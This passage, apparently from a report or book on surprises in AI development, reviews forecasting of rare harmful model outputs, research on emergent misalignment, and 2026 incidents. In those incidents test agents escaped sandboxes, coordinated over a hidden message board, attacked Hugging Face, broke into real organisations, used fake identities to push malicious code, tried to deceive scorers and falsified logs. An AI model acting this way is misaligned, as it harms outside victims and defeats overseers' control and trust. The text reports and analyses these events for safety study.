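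After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on a set of the benchmark's problems from the third quarter of 2025. The median expert had expected that score to come about five years later. The benchmark's problems change, so later scores could be lower, but FRI says its question will resolve at 33 per cent or more.

The gap is less dramatic when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment on FRI's post, the set had 15 hard problems. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, whereas the median forecast of 14 per cent corresponds to about two. With so few problems, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.2's true success rate runs from about 15 to 58 per cent. The forecast was too low, but one cannot tell from this result alone how far the experts had misjudged progress in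 programming.

The experts correctly predicted that models would improve on this benchmark but were wrong about how much. They did not have to give up any belief about what language models are. Some panelists' forecasts were much closer, and the top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent by 2030.

Repeated misses of this sort may matter more than a single miss, which is as easy to explain away as one stopped pump at the water plant. FRI had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Forecasters who are only unlucky should overestimate about as often as they underestimate, so those who keep missing in the same direction are probably assuming the wrong pace of progress.

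### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to people who will send billions, so harmful answers that never appeared in testing may appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from the test queries.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 999 times and harmful instructions once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, *p*. They estimate *p* for each test query, which gives them information even if no test answer was harmful. They then convert it to a score:

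ψ = −log(−log *p*).

Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest scores. Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large *n*, these scores lie close to a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a* × *Q*(*n*) + *b*.

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They extend the line to the number of queries expected in use, and convert the resulting score back to a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)). They named this the Gumbel-tail method because the highest scores in the data resemble a Gumbel distribution.

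Under the formula, each tenfold increase in queries divides −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 produces harmful instructions 0.1 per cent of the time, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so 1 per cent of the time. In natural logarithms, −log *p* falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives 3.1, and once more gives 2.0. These values correspond to forecasts of about 5 per cent for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about 13 per cent for the most dangerous in 100,000.

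Many small risks can also add up, even when no single query looks dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler log-normal model did worse.

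| What they forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an average of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some of the others must have been very far off. These large ratios mostly involved tiny probabilities, and the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. The method's forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the log-normal model. Such underestimates matter for safety because they may reassure a developer who ought to worry.

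They also forecast whether a model would choose answers that gave it more power, kept it running or moved its parameters elsewhere. Here they used multiple-choice questions and varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a business gives a model. The average error for the highest probability was 5 percentage points. Multiple-choice answers may not match what the model would do when free to write anything or to act.

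The method only works if someone can specify the behaviour in advance, because measuring an elicitation probability requires a test for whether an answer shows that behaviour. For the dangerous substances, the researchers looked for a particular sentence or a tell-tale word. The forecast estimates the probability of a behaviour the developer has already listed, so it can prevent a situational surprise but not a fundamental one. A broad test, such as whether a judge would find the answer harmful, covers more cases, just as symptom-based procedures cover causes that nobody listed, but someone still has to decide what counts as harm.

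Jones and colleagues also assumed that people would use the model for the same kinds of queries as in the test, though they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses. Their largest "deployments" were only about a thousand times the size of the tests, because checking a forecast for billions of queries was impractical.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a result that almost nobody had forecast. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, paired with answers that contained working code with security flaws. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers were malicious. These included recommendations to commit crimes, encouragement to self-harm and claims that AI should enslave people. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

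A control experiment showed that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than its flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues kept the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared.

Published rates vary widely. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the original work found about 20 per cent malicious answers for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1. A critic commenting on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about a follow-up study, pointed out that the 20 per cent came from questions the researchers had selected. On questions fixed beforehand, the rate was 5.7 per cent, close to the 5.2 per cent for a GPT-4o that had learned to comply with harmful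 requests. In Qwen-Coder-32B, an openly available model, 6 per cent of answers were misaligned and 33 per cent were incoherent.

The follow-up study found a much clearer effect. It fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of their answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and 99 per cent were coherent. The critic replied that bad medical advice is much closer to bad advice in general than insecure code is. That is a fair objection to comparing the rates, but nine in ten of the sports model's misaligned answers were not about sport.

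*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict the result in a pre-registered survey, which Betley and colleagues conducted before publishing. This comes closer to a test written in advance than most of the evidence about surprise. The experts had evidently believed that training on a narrow task would have narrow effects. The experiment refuted that belief, so the result was a fundamental surprise in the wider sense. A researcher who had always assumed that training generalises in strange ways might count it as one more example, but that general expectation would not have led her to ask a programming assistant about dictators.

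### How the surprise became a known type

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI soon repeated the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Wrong answers in every subject produced broad misalignment, and subtle errors produced slightly more of it than obvious ones. Broad misalignment also appeared in models without safety training, and in models that were rewarded for wrong answers rather than given examples to copy.

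They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a technique that breaks the activity into components people can often interpret. One component, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made their answers less malicious. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training it to give bad answers strengthens the malicious ones.

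Later work supports this account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the relevant pattern exists before any fine-tuning. Removing it throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* finds that models can learn to give bad advice on only one subject if researchers penalise other changes during training. But general misalignment fits the training data more efficiently, and the model drifts back to it once the penalty is removed.

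The origin of these characters is less certain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the components to web pages about villains and domination. Yet fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably cause misalignment, while fine-tuning on invented questions and answers with the same content did.

Other researchers doubt that the effect has much to do with malice. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes that the fine-tuned model has lost its filter and writes more like an ordinary person on the internet. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports misaligned answers in 4.5 and 5.9 per cent of coherent cases after training on harmless preferences, such as aesthetic ones. Almost any unusual training may therefore produce rates that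 low, but this does not explain rates of 30 or 40 per cent.

Whatever the right explanation, overseers can now treat the effect as a known type of failure and test fine-tuned models for it with standard questions. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect the toxic persona before malicious answers showed up in their tests. They also removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples. Researchers now produce misaligned models deliberately, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) begins with three, whose misalignment rates range from 26.8 to 34.5 per cent. If a fine-tuned model now turns malicious after learning bad financial advice, its developer may be surprised by the rate but not by the type of event. The developer could even apply the method of Jones and colleagues, because the behaviour is already defined and can be tested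 for.

A developer who concluded only that insecure code is dangerous, and filtered it out, would have made the fundamental surprise error, since training on bad advice about cars has the same effect. Most researchers seem to have avoided this error by changing their beliefs about training itself. They now expect a model trained on narrow examples to pick up the kind of character who would have written them.

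People who hold the new belief still cannot identify every case in advance. Owain Evans's team later added 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, to a model's training data (Qureshi, introduction to an interview with Evans). All of the facts fitted Adolf Hitler, and after training the model identified itself as him. An auditor would have found nothing to remove from the data, and the standard questions about malice might not have included asking the model who it was.

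## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that some AI agents they tested for dangerous abilities had acted against real companies or people during the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic develop AI models, and AISI is a government body that evaluates them. An *AI agent* is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.

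The tests measured how well an agent can break into computers. Typically, the testers hide a piece of data called a flag on another machine, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. The testers want to know the most a model can do, so they switch off the filters that normally block such work. They rely instead on other protections, such as a *sandbox*, a computing environment that separates the agent from other systems.

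### How OpenAI expected its tests to work

OpenAI described its test setup in a technical report on 26 August, after the attack. Each agent worked in its own sandbox. Many had no direct access to the internet but could fetch software through an internal service. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary from the same day, adds that the company intended agents in most tests to work alone.

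These accounts were given in hindsight, but OpenAI's test setup supports them. The company used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. It also gave many agents the same login for the internal software service. Neither choice makes much sense if the people responsible expected agents in separate sandboxes to cooperate.

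### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July, an agent that could not solve its task left a message for other agents in the software service. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part and left more than 70,000 messages and files. The three work for METR and Redwood Research, independent organisations that study risks from AI. OpenAI let them examine its records. They found that about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

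The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked. Early accounts, such as Fortune (2026) on 29 July, had said that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way, so hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so the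 agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first evening.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the attack. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

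The scores may already have contained a warning. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted method. If so, at least 269 tasks were impossible to solve as intended, but models had failed every attempt on only 198. A model would therefore have produced the right flag another way on at least 70 tasks.

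Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, it announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it and that it had told the police, but it did not yet know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents misusing credentials on its internal network. Its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored, and by 20 July the two companies had evidence that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

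### Warnings between May and July

The agents had been communicating and reaching the internet for weeks before the attack, and some people at OpenAI knew about it.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| 26 May | Used the software service to reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and message board activity |
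| 27 June | Searched the internal network | On-call staff traced this to an ExploitGym run and its message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the software service until it failed | Found that agents had taken control of the service, rebuilt it, closed the known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | Did not detect the agents' activity until 19 July |

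The repair in early July addressed the software service but not the agents. The security team found the flaw, reported it to the software's maker, and restarted the tests. By the next day, agents had found another way out. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board, although the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

This was a fundamental surprise error before the main event, much like the one at Davis-Besse, where the NRC filed a precursor of Three Mile Island under "Valve malfunctions". In both cases, someone in the organisation knew more than the people who decided on the repair. OpenAI's case is arguably worse in one respect, because Babcock & Wilcox had only one clear precursor to learn from. It is unclear why the on-call staff let the June run continue, but they may have thought it normal for agents to misbehave in a hacking test.

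### Anthropic's breaches

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. By the following day it had found six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that the two organisations it managed to reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

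The instructions to Claude, written before the event, stated that the test environment was a simulation with no internet access, which shows what the overseers believed. In fact the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. Neither company realised the machines were online until the review.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company it was meant to attack and found a real one with a matching web address. It took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In every run it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

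Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. It had noted in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the target was real.

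Anthropic judged the breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and settings around a model, so on this view people set up the test badly and the model mostly did what they asked. This explains much of Claude's behaviour, because Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Claude inferred that the systems it could reach were part of the exercise. It explains less of what Opus 4.7 did, because that model continued after recognising that the company was real.

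### AISI's tests on the open internet

AISI had deliberately connected its tests to the internet, so a forgotten connection cannot explain what Mythos 5 did there. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took outside the scope of a test between 25 and 28 July. These actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 per cent), and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 per cent). The other five models took no such actions.

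In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test itself. It had earlier judged the risk of internet access acceptable and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had not expected agents to use the access against real people. It had also not told the agents what they must not do online, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary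 for models with alignment training.

In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also went beyond their task in runs where the instructions were sufficient. AISI found mixed evidence on when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people, so it could not rule out that the agents sometimes treated these people as fictional.

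AISI's agents began these actions four days after OpenAI's announcement and two days after Anthropic had stopped its own cyber tests. People at AISI may have thought that OpenAI's case did not apply to them, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox and AISI's had permission to be online. That would be what Cook and Woods call distancing through differencing, although there is no direct evidence that anyone at AISI reasoned this way.

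### Whose beliefs the attack refuted

The belief that failed most clearly at OpenAI was that agents in separate sandboxes act independently. The overseers assumed that they could test each agent individually and that its mistakes would stay in its own run. The 1,200 agents showed that many runs could become one joint effort, with abilities that no single agent had.

The internal OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May already knew that agents could communicate, so the July attack could have surprised them mainly by its size and target. The leaders who approved the restart on 7 July believed they had dealt with the problem, and the attack proved them wrong. Hugging Face had no prior beliefs about OpenAI's sandboxes for the attack to contradict.

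OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 17 July suggests that this was also a fundamental surprise in Lanir's narrower sense. The company made contact as a possible victim and found out three days later that it was the source. Like Mr Webster, it learned that it had been wrong about its own position as well as about the outside world.

Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and others that acted as recruiters and pressed them to do so. This contradicts another belief a developer might hold, that an agent would cheat to get a better score on its own task. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. Most of those that joined had recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some agents refused, and wrote in their reasoning that it was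 unethical.

Training had helped give these agents a common purpose. OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate, and later found that training had occasionally rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate. The overseers wanted agents to collaborate when they provided a tool for it, but the model generalised to collaborating when they had not provided one. Researchers had seen similar generalisation from narrow training in emergent misalignment.

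### Misconfigured tests or mistaken beliefs

One can argue that the incidents were situational surprises, because most of the contributing factors were familiar. AI systems have long found unintended ways to score well, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misconduct across the major AI companies. The testers had also switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. When OpenAI restored the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack outside systems fell more than 100-fold in some tests. On this view, overseers need better settings and a few more checks.

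OpenAI gave some support to this view by describing the attack as an "outlier scenario" that involved "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". It listed impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals, but none of these was rare in its tests. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, the company had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving messages since May. The agents also rebuilt the message board the day after testing resumed, which would be surprising if the first one had required an unlikely coincidence.

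A surprise can be fundamental even if each of its ingredients was familiar, as the separate faults at Three Mile Island were. OpenAI knew that agents cheat and that software has flaws, but it had not designed its tests for agents that would find the flaws, tell one another about them and continue each other's work. The company now warns other organisations not to assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or that the limits of human attention will slow it down, which is a change in a general belief about attackers.

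The two readings fit the three cases to different degrees. OpenAI's case was a fundamental surprise, in the wider sense, for the people who ran its tests and security. At Anthropic, the open connection was an ordinary mistake, and learning about it did not require a new theory of agents. But the company had to give up its belief that it would notice if a test reached real systems, because about three months passed before anyone did. AISI's case lies in between, because AISI had considered and accepted the risk of internet access but was wrong about how far an agent would go.

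### Repairs and pauses

On 20 July, OpenAI removed the accounts the agents had created, disabled their message board and blocked ExploitGym from running. Doing only this would have repeated the mistake of early July on a larger scale. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It then paused *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release.

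When OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company wanted more evidence of alignment and tests of its safeguards before going ahead. This requirement resembles the safety case a nuclear operator has to make, but OpenAI would judge the evidence itself, through an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board.

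OpenAI has made a less dramatic change that may matter more. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had correctly traced an alert to agents using a message board and let the run continue. Under the new rule, responders no longer need to understand a surprise before acting on it, just as symptom-based procedures let reactor operators act before they understood what had gone wrong.

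OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitoring by studying this attack, so the estimate does not show how well the system would detect a different one. An earlier alert also might not have helped, given what happened to the June alert.

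OpenAI is also training the agents to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Unlike a new firewall, this treats their training as part of the cause. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded its alignment had failed as much as its security.

Anthropic planned closer monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on the outside firms it uses. It also decided that test environments need the same security as any other system that runs its models, even if everything in them is fictional. The OECD's incident database entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), reports that Anthropic also temporarily halted AI training, but an AI system wrote that summary. AISI has started requiring testers to justify internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block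 an agent's actions during a test.

OpenAI clearly made the fundamental surprise error in early July. It mostly avoided the error after the attack, since it changed its rules for stopping work, its training and its assumptions about attackers. Its emphasis on how much safer its commercial products are could still encourage distancing, because the tests of its newest models lack those products' safeguards.

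Anthropic's response is harder to judge. The company searched its records because of another company's accident and drew general lessons about test environments, which is the opposite of distancing. But it also listed ways its case differed from OpenAI's, and was cautiously optimistic that tighter monitoring and controls, with more work on alignment, could overcome this kind of risk. The AISI incident, made public five days after Anthropic's disclosure, weakens the explanation that Claude had mainly been misled about internet access, because AISI had granted that access deliberately. Anthropic acknowledged this difference between the two cases in a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and said it was analysing both in depth.

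### What outside investigators could check

According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off powerful new models. This is unlikely in the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents they were. Outsiders have much less evidence about why people at OpenAI made the decisions they did.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment but accepted free use of its models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they saw dated from 7 July or later. The earlier warnings from training, the company's safeguards and its planned repairs were outside the scope of their review. They could therefore describe in detail what the agents did, but could not explain why the staff on call in June let the run continue or judge whether the new rules will work.

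OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR and Redwood's report. The investigators state that, except where noted, this affected nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions. Unlike the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, METR and Redwood had no power to demand access.

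The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors by these agents and could not rule out deliberate deception. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified the record of at least one command. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

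Anthropic and AISI both planned to have METR review their incidents too, and Anthropic intended to provide all its transcripts and access to the models. With that access, investigators could rerun a test with one thing changed, such as the statement that there is no internet. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with OpenAI's research model because the company had cut off access to it after the attack.

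## Which kind of surprise to expect from advanced AI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face can look like the result of bad test settings or like proof that OpenAI had misunderstood its agents. Researchers disagree similarly about future AI systems. Some expect ordinary safety practice to handle whatever these systems do, while others expect the systems' behavior to show that the beliefs behind that practice are wrong. Resilience engineers doubt that anyone can know in advance which group is right.

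### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case for ordinary practice is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They don't use Lanir's terms. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades while remaining under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin their argument about safety with the point that organisations trust a system with important tasks only after it has done well at small ones. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible took this literally, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI models have already shown some deception, which they consider an important problem but "a mere engineering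 problem".

Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the engineering already exists. Under the principle of *least privilege*, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it when it passes a safety threshold, and designers can make its actions reversible. These measures don't depend on knowing why a system misbehaves, so they resemble the symptom-based procedures of nuclear plants. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack a company online, whether the agent is cheating, confused or malicious. This independence from causes is the best reason to expect mostly situational surprises, because a new cause of failure matters less if an old response still works. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that controlling AI without alignment (without first giving it the right aims) "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

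They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends mostly on events that have yet to happen.

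Narayanan and Kapoor expect an unpredictable future, but they think AI's technical abilities are easier to forecast than its social effects. Some harmful effects of chatbots on their users surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not happen. They cite a 2021 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo about what 2026 would look like, which was accurate about the technology but not about its social impact. They therefore think fundamental surprises about society are possible, but expect few about whether people can control AI.

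They also wrote that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". In Lanir's terms, the evidence against it would be a fundamental surprise to anyone who had relied on it. Several of their beliefs depend on the belief that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. If this is false, an agent might persuade the people who are supposed to control it to let it evade their control. In their opinion, experiments with charitable donations do not settle the matter, because people often give voluntarily.

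The journalist Derek Thompson objected that AI differs from earlier technologies because some of its risks are unknown even to its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, replied that society should invest in defences that work wherever a risk comes from. In their view, restricting the most capable models would gain only a few months before others caught up. They point out that programs that find software flaws have long outperformed unaided people, and that defenders adopted them even though attackers could download them too. They admit that past transitions in computer security were painful, and that 15-year-olds could once bring down leading shopping sites.

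This reply deals mainly with people who misuse AI, and is less convincing about AI agents that act on their own, since they may be inside the defences from the start. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a response from the AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes the claim that control without alignment is enough.

### More of the same, until it is different

In 2022, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts named after an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt argues that larger quantities can lead to new kinds of behaviour, and gives four main examples in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (2022).

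| Approximate date | What increased | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Affordable storage | Learning from data became a practical way to build AI |
| 2015 | Computing power and data | Deep neural networks overtook simpler methods |
| 2020 | Size of language models | Models could do new tasks from instructions or a few examples |
| 2021 | Length of training | Some networks suddenly learned to generalise |

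The last of these, known as "grokking", shows how further training can overturn a reasonable conclusion about a network. Researchers trained networks on artificial problems in logic and mathematics. After 1,000 training steps, the networks got all the training examples right but almost none of the new ones. After about 100,000 steps, their results on new examples suddenly began to improve, and by a million steps they were almost perfect. A researcher who had stopped at 50,000 steps would have had good evidence that the networks could only memorise.

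The gaps between Steinhardt's four examples are 20 years, five years and one year. He concludes that trends will break more and more often, so predicting the future by extrapolating from them is self-defeating. Four dates are weak evidence for this, and Steinhardt notes that his choice of examples was probably biased towards recent ones. He still expected a carefully compiled list to support his conclusion, and offered to bet on it.

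A critic commented that the post showed at most that such changes are hard to predict, and gave no evidence that philosophical argument is a better way to predict them than data. Steinhardt replied that he was not claiming that. He thought most machine learning researchers would base 95 per cent of a prediction on data and 5 per cent on philosophy, whereas his own split was about 70 to 30.

An overseer who accepts Steinhardt's argument expects the next model to do something that no trend suggested. A strange new ability would fit this expectation, but it might still contradict the specific beliefs she used to choose her tests, as emergent misalignment did for many researchers.

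Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that developers grow AI systems through training instead of crafting them part by part, so the systems acquire drives that nobody chose. They compare this with evolution, which favoured humans who ate energy-rich food, yet humans invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. In a 2025 episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares discussed the contrast between growing and crafting, and whether anyone can predict the behaviour of something "grown".

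According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a system's drives may seem harmless while it is too weak to resist correction. By the time it is powerful enough for those drives to do harm, it may also be powerful enough to prevent a second attempt. Nobody could then learn from the first fundamental surprise. Yudkowsky and Soares would not be surprised, since they have described the event in advance, like the Babcock & Wilcox engineer who foresaw Three Mile Island in a memorandum.

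Their argument depends on several steps, some better supported than others. Experiments have shown that training can produce tendencies developers did not intend, but no experiment can show directly that a future system would gain enough power to defeat all human efforts to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this step because they think people can prevent even a very capable system from acquiring that much power.

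### Preparing without knowing which kind will come

David Woods's work on resilience implies that preparing to be wrong is more useful than arguing about which kind of surprise will come. He expects every lasting system to meet what he calls model surprise, so overseers need spare capacity and need to revise their beliefs while events are still unfolding.

In 2025, Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and Woods reported an experiment on how this problem affects people who work with AI. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess historical patient cases with several kinds of AI assistance for spotting emergencies. The participants did better with the AI when it was most correct and worse when it was most misleading. The researchers concluded that organisations should test people and AI together, including on cases where the AI performs badly. The experiment did not involve AI agents,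 but it is a warning to overseers who use AI to monitor other AI, because the monitor's errors can lead them to make the same errors.

Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025), in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, give a mathematical reason why an automatic monitor may be least useful in the cases overseers have not anticipated. They write about mobile phone networks, but their argument applies to most systems that learn from data. Training chooses the settings θ that give the lowest average loss *R*, where loss measures the cost of mistakes. That average has two parts:

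*R*(θ) = average loss from ordinary events + average loss from a rare event *D*.

Each part is already weighted by how often its events occur. As the probability of *D* approaches zero, so does the second part, and training rewards preparation for *D* less and less.

Suppose a monitor's ordinary mistakes cost £1 a day on average, and a £100,000 disaster has a one in ten million chance of happening each day. The disaster adds only a penny to the average daily cost. Training would favour a monitor whose ordinary mistakes cost 2 per cent less over one that prevents the disaster altogether.

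Engineers can give rare events more weight in training, but only if they have examples of them. Matthiesen and colleagues regard inventing examples of "unknown unknowns" as futile, so they favour systems that continue to learn during operation. But some widely used learning methods cannot adapt to a severe change. Sensors also measure only a small part of what is happening, so normal and disrupted states may produce similar readings. Pressurizer readings misled the operators at Three Mile Island in this way.

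These results are theoretical, and a monitor that has learned broad concepts might recognise some disasters it has never seen. Still, the results support Woods's view that overseers need people with time to investigate, spare computers to repeat a test, and someone who can stop the work without first proving what is wrong.

This advice does not specify how much spare capacity is enough, and almost any outcome would be consistent with it. It also assumes that overseers will still be able to act after the surprise, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny for the case they fear most. There is more agreement about less extreme cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience, though mainly for society as a whole. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* similarly holds that nobody can predict the consequences of AI, but that researchers can study them as they happen.

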